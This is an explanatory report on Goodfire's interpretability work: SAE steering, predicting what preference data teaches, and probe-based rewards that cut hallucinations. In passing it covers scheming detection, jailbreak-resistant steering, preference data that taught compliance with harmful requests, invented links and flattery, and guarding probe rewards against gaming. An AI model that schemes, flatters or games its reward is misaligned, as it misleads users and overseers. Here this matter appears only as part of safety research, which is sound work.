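# Goodfire's theory of change: using interpretability to design AI models

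## Goodfire's aim and its move from steering models to training them

Goodfire is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in 2024 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Ho had founded RippleMatch, a recruiting start-up, where Balsam was the first engineer. McGrath had started the interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In a 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host holds a small stake in the company, Balsam recalled adding generative AI to RippleMatch's product and finding it hard to build with a system whose inner workings he could not see. McGrath wanted to find out what interpretability was good for, and thought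 starting a company was the best way to test it.

Goodfire argues that developers build AI models without understanding them, but that people can learn to read a model's internals, and that this lets them change what they read. It concludes that people can design models instead of training them and hoping they turn out well, as they do today.

### The argument and its three promises

Ho made the argument most fully in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay of July 2025. As evidence that developers lack understanding, he cited a series of embarrassing failures at the large laboratories. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users excessively and urge them into impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, but they couldn't trace that feeling to a change inside the model, and the problem became clear only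 when users complained. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* the same year, Ho added another case, in which researchers trained a model further on insecure computer code and it began praising dictators and talking of enslaving humanity. He compared AI developers to the builders of early steam engines, who made boilers bigger without understanding thermodynamics, and some of the boilers blew up. He also granted that those engines started the Industrial Revolution anyway. On his argument, a technology can be useful before people understand it, but they can't know when it will fail.

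The claim that a model's internals are readable rests partly on access. Developers have every weight (the numbers that training adjusts) and can record every intermediate value, which no biologist can do with a brain. Recording these values doesn't guarantee understanding them, so Ho also pointed to structure that researchers had already found. Goodfire had recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the internal values of Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, and another group had found that language models arrange numbers along helices and add them by rotation. These results are striking, but they are only a handful of successes from very large systems. Ho wrote that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour interpretability can ultimately explain.

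Three benefits are supposed to follow:

- **Safety.** Some dangerous traits are hard to catch from outputs alone: scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to comply), or written reasoning that does not match how the model reached its answer. Someone who can read the internals can test for these directly, and can compare two versions of a model to see what an update changed.
- **Reliability.** A programmer follows an error message to a line of code. Ho wants the same for models, so that an engineer can trace a failure to a part of the network and to the training data behind it, and then repair it.
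- **Scientific discovery.** Some models trained on scientific data outperform experts, so they may contain knowledge that no person has. McGrath and co-authors had extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to a grandmaster. Goodfire later added a class of Alzheimer's biomarkers that it found inside a biological model.

Discovery and much of safety testing require only reading a model's internals. Repairing a model also requires changing it, and a change counts as design only if it does what the designer intended and little else. Goodfire's products in its first two years were largely a test of whether changes to a model could meet that condition.

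### How a feature is found, labelled and turned up

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes them, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, the list that passes from layer to layer has 4,096 entries for each token. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept. Researchers often represent a feature as a direction, and shifting the whole list of numbers in that direction strengthens the concept.

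Single neurons, the network's individual computing units, seemed a poor place to look for concepts. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to store than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large list.

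Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, gives the recipe. The team ran a collection of a million real chatbot conversations through Llama 3 8B and recorded the activations at layer 19. Write *x* for the activations at one token and *h* for the strengths of the features. The SAE computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

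where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each column of the matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices to make this quantity small:

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|h\|_1$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction of *x*. The other term penalises having many SAE features active at once, and β sets the balance between the two.

Later in 2024 Goodfire applied broadly the same method to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. One of the resulting features was for talking like a pirate. An SAE's features come without names, so Goodfire automated the labelling. For each feature, it collected snippets of text on which the feature was active, weakly as well as strongly, and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, what they had in common. If the snippets were all in pirate dialect, that became the label. To check a label, Goodfire had a language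 model use it to tell a snippet that activated the feature from one that did not. Labelling worked worst on many of the most influential features, which tend to be active on punctuation and formatting marks. Claude would describe the punctuation but miss what the feature stored about the surrounding text.

Turning the pirate feature up means raising its entry in *h* while the model runs, converting the altered list back into activations, and letting the model carry on from there. The SAE's reconstruction is never exact, so Goodfire puts the leftover, ε = *x* − *x̂*, back in untouched:

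$$\tilde{x} = W_{dec}\,\tilde{h} + b_{dec} + \varepsilon$$

This is steering: changing a finished model's behaviour by raising or lowering features while it runs, with its weights left alone.

Goodfire's own researchers have since questioned whether anyone needs the SAE. In *Neurons Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread the cat-and-car neuron and others like it. He reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of that early image model were easy to interpret, but that 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including McGrath, found that neurons in language models were predictable and could be described concisely. Outside researchers have been more sceptical. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post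 claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford thinks Cammarata's essay amounts to little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of top models' inner workings below 0.01 per cent. Cammarata himself calls his claim a working hypothesis. If it holds, reading a model takes much less work, but a better unit of analysis does not resolve Hilton's objection about how much remains unread.

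### Ember and the limits of steering

The September 2024 release was a chat window where users could talk to Llama 3 8B, see which features had contributed most to a reply, and turn some up or down to change the reply. In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, an online service that gave programmers the same controls over Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. They could set a feature's strength by hand, or describe the behaviour they wanted and let a tool named Auto Steer choose the features and strengths. They could also make steering conditional, so that the program turned up the feature for refusing when the features showed signs of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards). Goodfire reported that this made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its performance.

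Ember could also be used to read a model's activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as whether a claim is false, from a model's activations. Goodfire built a similar classifier from three features, "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", which judged the sentiment of financial text with 75 per cent accuracy. Goodfire continued this kind of reading after it stopped working on Ember.

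Strong steering could make a model's answers less accurate. For Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the team repeatedly asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy, raising the strength of the pirate feature slightly each time. At 0.4 a few touches of pirate speech appeared, and around 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1 many were wrong, and the model had rescaled astronomical quantities to modest nautical ones, with speeds in knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was false. Goodfire did not know why strengthening a style should impair the model's recall of facts.

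The scoring also missed factual errors. Goodfire had Claude rate each answer for coherence and for how much it sounded like a pirate, but not for whether the astronomy was correct, so the answer at 1.4 still scored high. A developer relying on that score would have shipped a model that gave fluent, pirate-like answers with factual errors.

Steering also had less obvious problems. Some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. The team guessed that the network spreads some features over several layers, so an SAE at one layer captures only part of them. A single feature was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but suppressing one often required turning down several near-duplicates, perhaps because later layers restored what had been removed. The SAEs that steered best were also narrower than the ones likely to classify best, so one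 SAE could not easily serve both purposes. No SAE captured everything in the activations, and the remainder, ε, is computation that nobody has labelled or can steer.

Steering is still somewhat useful, since at moderate strength it produced the pirate voice on demand and left most facts intact. But Ho said in the Sequoia Capital interview that Goodfire could steer reasonably well in certain situations and had not "quite cracked" precise edits that yield a usable model without unintended side effects.

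Goodfire no longer offers Ember's steering service. In February 2026 it added notices to its 2024 posts to announce that it had withdrawn support for its SAE demo and programming interface. By September 2026, the product menu on the page for Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) listed only Silico, a newer platform.

### When the emphasis changed

Goodfire's own announcements show fairly closely when it made the move. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), its August 2024 funding announcement, compared the coming product to "brain surgery" on a model and promised customers that it would reduce their need for expensive retraining.

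By early 2025, Goodfire was using broader language, writing on its *About Us* page that a safe passage to advanced AI requires "deep understanding and intentional design of AI systems". Goodfire was therefore using the phrase "intentional design" at least a year before it started the programme that now has that name.

Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, from April 2025, presents Ember as the company's flagship. Ho said he wanted tools that make neural networks easy to "understand, design, and fix from the inside out". The announcement lists training among the things Ember would improve but doesn't explain how. In his July essay, Ho asked for richer control over the training process. He compared current practice to flooding a tree with fertiliser, and the approach he wanted to growing bonsai. When his Sequoia interviewers asked whether that meant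 shaping a model during training or editing it afterwards, he said Goodfire would do both and that it remained to be seen which worked best.

On 5 February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million Series B round at a $1.25 billion valuation. It does not mention Ember and instead describes a "model design environment", a platform for examining models and their data, improving their behaviour and monitoring them in use. The platform has two purposes, intentional design and scientific discovery. Goodfire wrote that it was "beginning to invest more energy into" training, which is part of intentional design. It had already halved a language model's hallucinations (confident false statements) with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), which turns probe readings into a training reward.

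Goodfire still uses the verb "steer" on its current company page, but now applies it to training, writing that understanding a model's structures "lets us steer what models learn". Its product page *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico, a model design environment, as a workspace for training and debugging. The company also still inspects finished models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups evaluating OpenAI's models and safeguards.

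Goodfire's aim broadened from editing models in 2024 to designing them by early 2025, and it did not change in 2026. Its method did change, from adjusting activations in finished models built by others to working on training, the process that sets a model's weights. The commitment of money and the end of the old service came in February 2026, but Ho had already discussed the idea in his writing and interviews in 2025.

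### The reasons, stated and inferred

McGrath explained the move in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published on the day of the Series B. He uses "intentional design" more narrowly than the funding announcement does, to mean using interpretability to see and choose what a model learns during training.

McGrath's main complaint is that developers train models by guess-and-check. They train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the objective, and train again, hoping the evaluations catch everything that matters. An engineer would call this open-loop control, like a heater that runs on a timer regardless of the room's temperature. McGrath wants a closed loop, in which developers watch what the model is learning and correct it during training.

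He also argues that models always learn more from data than its authors intend. A model trained on sums worked out in pirate dialect gets better at sums but also starts talking like a pirate. For each example, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the model's numerical weights would change the error. Training then adjusts all the weights accordingly. This procedure doesn't separate the arithmetic from the dialect, so the model learns both. Goodfire proposes breaking the gradient down into labelled features and choosing among them.

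Another reason for the move is that developers can currently give a model very little feedback during training. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes outputs with higher reward scores more likely, so an expert's whole opinion of an answer is reduced to one number. McGrath thinks interpretability could let developers apply a sentence of criticism to the parts of the network it concerns. He expects the early gains to come in post-training, which follows the main training on text and shapes a model's behaviour, because by then the model has formed most of the concepts that interpretability researchers need to find.

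He also has a motive related to his own field. Interpretability has lacked a convincing measure of progress, and training could provide one because researchers can check whether it produced the result they wanted.

McGrath does not say that steering disappointed Goodfire, but it is fairly safe to infer that disappointment contributed to the move. Goodfire had reported that steering made the model less accurate about facts, Ho had conceded the side effects, and the steering service closed in the month that the training programme opened. It is harder to tell how much commercial motives mattered. Ember suited developers who used Llama unmodified, whereas Goodfire now addresses organisations that train or fine-tune their own models, which are presumably fewer and richer customers. A wider shift in the field may also have contributed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025),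 by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how that team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. McGrath thanks Nanda for comments on his essay but does not give DeepMind's change of course as a reason for Goodfire's.

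## How interpretability is meant to guide what a model learns

McGrath's proposal depends on knowing, for each piece of training text, which concepts the next weight update would strengthen. Developers could then discard unwanted concepts before the model learns them, instead of finding them in tests afterwards. McGrath compares this to the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering. He denies that it means writing networks by hand, because the model would still learn from data and people would only choose which of the concepts in it the model learns.

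### Scoring the lessons in one piece of text

In his Goodfire essay, McGrath uses a passage in which the model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. An SAE gives the strength of each feature at each token. Backpropagation gives a gradient at each token, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each activation rose slightly. The inner product of a feature's direction with that gradient (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up) tells how the error would change if the feature got stronger. McGrath weights this by the feature's activation and averages over the passage:

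$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}\,\langle d_i,\, g_t\rangle$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *a*<sub>i,t</sub> is the activation of feature *i* at token *t*, *d*<sub>i</sub> is the feature's direction and *g*<sub>t</sub> is the gradient at that token. The table below uses invented numbers for a three-token passage. Each cell shows an activation multiplied by an inner product.

| Feature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Score |
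|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech | 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 4 × (−0.6) = −2.4 | −3.0 ÷ 3 = −1.0 |
| Arithmetic | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2 | 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3 | −1.5 ÷ 3 = −0.5 |

The gradient points towards higher error, and training moves the weights the other way. So a negative score means that more of the feature would lower the error, and training on the passage will tend to strengthen it. A positive score means training will tend to weaken it. This passage would strengthen both features, and pirate speech twice as much as arithmetic. (A chart of the update itself, instead of the gradient, would flip the signs.)

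The score is rough, and McGrath calls the approach "somewhat hacky". A feature with zero activation at a token scores zero there whatever the gradient is, as pirate speech does at token 2, so the score can miss a concept that training would introduce from nothing. It also describes changes to activations without identifying which weights will change. Still, it showed that his passage also strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with sums or pirates and which a developer would probably not have looked for.

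### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

The simplest way to teach the model the maths without the pirate dialect would be to subtract the pirate component from every gradient before it reaches the weights. If the pirate direction *d* has length one, the edited gradient is *g* − ⟨*g*, *d*⟩*d*. McGrath reports that this eventually fails. The text still contains pirate words, so the model can still lower its error by predicting them, and the rest of the gradient favours any other change that makes them more likely. Training can strengthen a neighbouring feature or change another layer until the model talks like a pirate in a way the subtraction doesn't prevent. Goodfire had seen a similar problem in steering, where suppressing one behaviour often meant turning down several near-duplicate features.

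McGrath's alternative is "not fighting backprop", his name for a group of techniques that change how the gradient flows and that training has not got round in Goodfire's experiments so far. The essay doesn't explain the mechanism, but preventative steering, a related published technique, shows how one can work. Suppose engineers artificially switch on the pirate feature during training. The model then predicts the pirate words without having learned the dialect, so those words add little to the error and the gradient pushes the model only weakly to learn it. The arithmetic mistakes remain, and training corrects them. When the engineers remove the artificial boost, most of the dialect should disappear. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Balsam and McGrath, describes the programme similarly, as shaping the loss landscape (how the error varies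 with the weights) to control what a model learns.

### Choosing in plain language

With scores for labelled features and an algorithm that can act on them, developers could use a sentence of criticism as a training signal. If an expert wrote "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", software would find the features whose labels match and leave their contribution out of the model's update. McGrath thinks developers might even reverse that contribution, so that training on pirate text would remove pirate speech.

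McGrath then replaces the expert with a language model that is given a written constitution, a list of principles for how the trained model should behave. The language model would look at what the trained model is about to learn from each example and decide what the trained model should generalise from it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI also uses written principles, but a model applies them to outputs, and they affect the weights through an ordinary training signal. McGrath wants to apply the principles directly to backpropagation. He concedes that the pirate case is a toy example, since a developer could generate the same sums in plain English. He says the advantage of his version is that it needs no extra data and works on one example at a time.

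The labels seem to be the weak point. Goodfire's automatic labelling did worst on many of the most influential features, and a reader applying a constitution can't exclude a lesson it doesn't recognise. McGrath adds that features may change meaning during training, which would make their labels outdated.

McGrath names four methods as inspiration, all published by other researchers. They are preventative steering; concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a concept from the activations during training; gradient routing, which masks gradients so that chosen data changes only chosen parts of the network; and patterning, which starts from a desired way of generalising and works back to the data that would produce it. McGrath writes that algorithms exist for learning the maths in training data without the dialect, but he does not describe them. He also writes that Goodfire's current techniques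 can shape relatively simple behaviours. Goodfire has yet to deliver the complete loop, in which a sentence of criticism leads to a selective update on a single example. The work it published in June 2026 operates on whole datasets, and people choose the concepts before training starts.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

A preference dataset pairs each prompt with a chosen response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. If the chosen responses happen to contain more emojis, the model may also learn to use more of them.

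Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about this kind of training. If π₀ is the model beforehand, *r* the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and β a number that sets how closely training holds the model to its starting point, the best attainable model is

$$\pi_*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

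They then treat the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as helpfulness, politeness and emojis. Each concept raises or lowers a response's probability by its own factor, and a developer can cancel an unwanted concept's effect by subtracting its score from the reward. This step is valid only if the concepts are independent, and many of the later problems come from cases where they aren't.

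Their test data was Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its open Olmo 3 models. They trained an SAE on layer 24 of a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers. They then ran the SAE over both responses in every pair. Because an SAE often splits one behaviour into many narrow features, they grouped features that tend to be active together. They also grouped the pairs by the topics of their responses. For each topic, they measured how much more a concept appeared in chosen responses than in rejected ones. They compared this difference with the rest of the dataset because chosen responses may simply be longer and activate more features of every kind. They kept only the differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

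A second version of the analysis grouped the prompts to find lessons that apply only to certain requests. Refusing is right for a dangerous question but wrong for a harmless one, and an average over the dataset hides this difference.

Then they ran DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. The dataset-wide predictions reached an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in how much the concepts changed. The prompt-specific predictions reached 0.58, and many of those prompt groups made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. The 0.9 is impressive, but the same SAE measured both the prediction and the outcome, on prompts from Dolci itself, so both would miss any behaviour that the SAE had no feature for. The behaviours that the team later tested by other means are therefore better evidence.

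Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's June 2026 account of the work, gives the most vivid examples. In one group of pairs, the prompt presented a harmful request as fiction, the chosen response complied and the rejected response refused. As predicted, preference training made two Llama and two Olmo models more likely to comply with harmful requests on standard safety benchmarks. It also made them less likely to refuse harmless requests, which is an improvement. Another group taught the model to add links when people asked for help with sensitive topics, and nearly all of the links were invented. A third taught it to praise users for pseudo-profound physics, though its score on general tests of sycophancy barely changed. In the strangest group, the prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The chosen responses wrote the scene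 vividly and the rejected ones declined. Few people would think to write a test for that, which is a good reason to read the data first.

In September 2026, Ai2 published its own account of the same experiments, not an independent replication. The account links to Goodfire's June work, quotes two of the paper's authors and repeats the findings on harmful requests and fish. Ai2 also explains that Goodfire could do the study because Ai2 releases the individual preference pairs, the intermediate versions of its models and the training recipes. The two accounts differ in one detail. Ai2 writes that preference training made Olmo more willing to produce the fish stories, but Bhalla and colleagues measured that change in Llama 3.1 8B.

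### How well the fixes worked

Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept:

- **Data filtering** removes the examples, or single tokens, that teach it.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, so that the model can attribute the trait to the instruction. Developers drop the instruction afterwards.
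- **Activation steering** pushes the activations towards the trait during training, as in the pirate example above.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts the concept's score from the reward: *r′* = *r* − λ*s*<sub>u</sub>, where *s*<sub>u</sub> scores the unwanted concept and λ sets the strength.

The team first planted traits in the model. After they altered the data for 5 per cent of prompts, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and all four fixes reduced this. Token filtering did worse on diffuse traits such as cheerfulness, which isn't tied to particular words. The team computed the direction for each planted trait from separate examples, so this experiment tests the fixes much more than the search for traits. Goodfire reports in its post that its pipeline also identified the goblin trait.

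Reward shaping worked best on safeguards. Across the four models (7 to 70 billion parameters), it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Goodfire presents this as an improvement in both safety and performance. The paper's claim is slightly more cautious, that reward shaping kept much of the accuracy that preference training had added. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit on safeguards, and the team left it out of the results.

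The team first tried to amplify refusal by steering the model while it trained on the chosen responses, but the refusal direction lost some of its effect on the trained model. They suspect that the data was teaching compliance and that training compensated for the steering. Steering towards refusal on the *rejected* responses worked better, because it accounted for the refusals there and so reduced the pressure on the model to learn to avoid them. This is decent evidence for McGrath's principle, from a more realistic setting than the example of a pirate doing arithmetic.

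Formatting habits were not independent of one another. When the team tried to suppress bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules or em dashes one at a time, the others usually declined too. Simple probes behaved like general style detectors. SAE features were narrower and had fewer side effects, but they also reduced formatting less.

The prompt-specific behaviours were even harder to fix. The best fix reduced the fish stories, the physics flattery, the invented links and a habit of recognising benchmark questions on average, but only the result for links was statistically significant. The model still invented some links, and Goodfire expects to need other methods, including RLFR. After the team removed the fish stories from the preference data, preference training still made the model more likely to write them, and the team found even more similar stories in the earlier SFT data.

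Goodfire can therefore predict much more than it can fix. Some outside work suggests the same. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a test in which researchers scored 25,000 fine-tuning examples for their likely contribution to a behaviour, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. Their scoring methods included variants of an activation-based method from Goodfire. They concluded that filtering works much worse than one would expect.

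### Whether models come apart into readable parts

Every step described so far needs parts that people can name, and Goodfire has mostly used SAEs to find them. Cammarata argues for reading neurons instead, partly because of his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative responses, counted separately) have one main function and about 7 per cent have two related functions, with 2 to 4 per cent unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

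He explains the apparent muddle as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it already detects to related things. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron mixed unrelated things. If he is right, using an SAE is an unnecessary step that leaves researchers studying an approximation of the network instead of the network itself. He warns that his percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job.

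The follow-up by Tigges and colleagues in November gave firmer measurements for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's error by only 2.9 per cent. A second language model, given a written description of a neuron, could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, simulating the neuron token by token from its description reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing it. The team accepts that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

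The best-known objections predate that paper and respond only to the essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Potts also said that the essay does not make the underlying problems any easier, and Hilton thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. The November measurements give the claim some evidence, but describing each neuron well is still far from explaining what thousands of them compute together.

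Outside measurements support both sides. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as SAE features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model, and repeated the test on 23. Within each family of standard models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000, which is a lot to read even if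 each neuron is clear. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used, and wanted to see the method tried on jailbreaks and on patterns that a model must pick up from the prompt itself, which are closer to the situations in which a safety team would need it.

Methods built on SAEs would change less than the argument might suggest. McGrath's score works for neurons with hardly any change. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, so the neuron's activation can replace the feature's, and its vector can replace the feature's direction. This would avoid training a second network and leave no unexplained remainder. Reward shaping and filtering, however, need accurate detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap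 found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. SAEs and probes may well still be used for detection even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

SAE features predicted how preference training on Dolci would change Llama, and that result would hold even if neurons turned out to be the better unit. Switching to neurons would not obviously help with the failed repairs. Flattery about physics combines a kind of prompt with a kind of response, and a developer who wants to remove it must do so without affecting politeness, physics or justified agreement. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that future methods will have to represent how concepts contain and depend on one another, which a list of separate neurons or SAE features does not do.

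## The hallucination experiment and the risk of training on internal signals

Goodfire's first published demonstration of intentional design was RLFR, in February 2026. It changes the reward and leaves the training data and the gradient alone. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used it to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google.

RL works well when a program can check the answer, such as a sum or code. A long biography is much harder to check, because someone has to look up every claim in it, and a training run produces millions of attempts. The team's idea was to do the fact-checking once, train probes to predict the verdicts from Gemma's activations, and use the probes as the reward from then on.

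This can only work if the activations hold information about truth that the model fails to use. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath gave some reasons to expect that they do. People make things up all over the internet, so a model can predict their text better if it represents when a writer is making things up. The model also needs to be able to invent facts when someone asks it for fiction.

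### From a false claim to a reward

The team had Gemma answer about 21,000 prompts on people, medicine, law, history and similar subjects, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extracted about five million checkable claims from the answers and looked them up on the web. It found 23 per cent of them unsupported, or about 15 in a typical answer of 65 claims. From Gemini's labels the team trained four probes, which work in sequence:

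1. A localization probe reads the activations token by token and marks where each factual claim starts and stops.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it at 0.7 or above.
3. Software then shows Gemma the flagged claim and asks it to keep, retract or correct it, and to write a short continuation that does so.
4. A retraction probe or a correction probe, depending on what Gemma chose, estimates the probability that the continuation dealt with the error.

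In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, the model credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, then stopped to check the claim and changed the number to seven. Untrained Gemma maintained 39 per cent of its false claims, and only 15 per cent of its attempted corrections succeeded. Its retractions succeeded 69 per cent of the time, but it rarely made them.

The probe's estimate, *p*, becomes the reward:

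$$R_{\text{correct}} = \mathrm{clip}(p), \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,\mathrm{clip}(p-\lambda)$$

Here "clip" keeps the value between 0.1 and 0.95. Admitting ignorance is easier than supplying the right fact, so a model rewarded equally for both would probably retract nearly everything. The factor 0.65 reduces the reward for a retraction, and λ rises whenever retractions exceed 40 per cent of the revisions. The original Gemma also judges whether each revision is readable and specific. Revisions that are vague or keep the original claim receive no reward, and unreadable ones receive −0.2.

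Over 360 updates, training compared 32 attempts at each flagged claim and made the better ones more likely. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the text from the model being trained, so that model could not raise its reward by rearranging its own activations.

### Where the 58 per cent comes from

On 999 held-out prompts, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. The table gives the average number of false claims per answer, calculated from Prasad and colleagues' published results for three training runs. In the trained column, the model drafts 32 revisions for each flagged claim and the reward probes help pick one.

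| | Untrained Gemma | Trained Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| With revisions placed in the text | 13.0 | 9.6 |
| Net number the revisions resolve | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| False claims left | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Reduction from 17.5 | 31% | 58% |

Only 10 of the 58 points, the drop from 17.5 to 15.8, come from the trained model itself. Training rewarded only the revisions, not the original answers, so this drop is a side effect of practice at revising. The trained model makes almost exactly as many claims as before, so the improvement is real and not just the result of saying less.

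Another 35 points come from placing the revisions in the text. The model continues writing from its own correction, so it doesn't build further claims on the mistake, and it may also become more careful. Even without training, Gemma gains about 25 points this way, according to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the paper.

The last 13 points are claims that the revisions repaired, minus true claims that they spoiled. "Repaired" is generous, because the false sentence stays in the answer, followed by a retraction. The retraction may be only a statement that the model doesn't recognise a paper it has just cited.

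The same monitor reduces hallucinations by 31 per cent in untrained Gemma, and training adds another 27 points. Drafting 32 revisions matters little, since the trained system still achieves a reduction of about 57 per cent with one draft. Goodfire's claim, announced with its Series B, that it had halved hallucinations referred to the model and the monitor together. A developer who deployed the trained model without the monitor would get a 10 per cent reduction.

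The monitor also missed 44 per cent of false claims, a recall of 0.56. Its precision was 0.85, meaning that 85 per cent of the claims it flagged were false. Of the errors the monitor caught, the trained model fixed 22 per cent, properly retracted 36 per cent and left 42 per cent unresolved.

False alarms became more damaging with training. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, untrained Gemma kept the claim over a third of the time, while the trained model almost never did, probably because keeping a claim earned no reward. As a result, the trained model needlessly withdrew or rewrote roughly one true claim per answer. In about 3 per cent of answers, a bad revision derailed the rest of the answer. For example, when asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model said midway that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting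 what it had said.

General ability mostly held up. Nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by a point or less in either direction, while MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In the podcast, McGrath attributed the benchmark changes to noise, and Goodfire reports no degradation. Those conclusions seem hasty for MMLU, because the test has about 14,000 questions and a two-point drop is larger than sampling error would usually produce. The benchmarks are also an imprecise check. The team measured Gemma before the experiment's training at 23.3 on a mathematics test where Google reports 83.8, a gap the team thinks may come from differences in prompting and in how the software extracts answers.

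### The price and the grader

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for the first 300 updates would have cost about $344,000. Their probes cost about $3,800, some 90 times less, but that excludes the labelling used to train them. At the same price per search, and assuming one search per request, checking the five million claims and grading the practice revisions would cost roughly $58,000. With that included, the probes would be about six times cheaper for a single run. Reusing them in more runs would spread the labelling cost and bring the ratio closer to 90.

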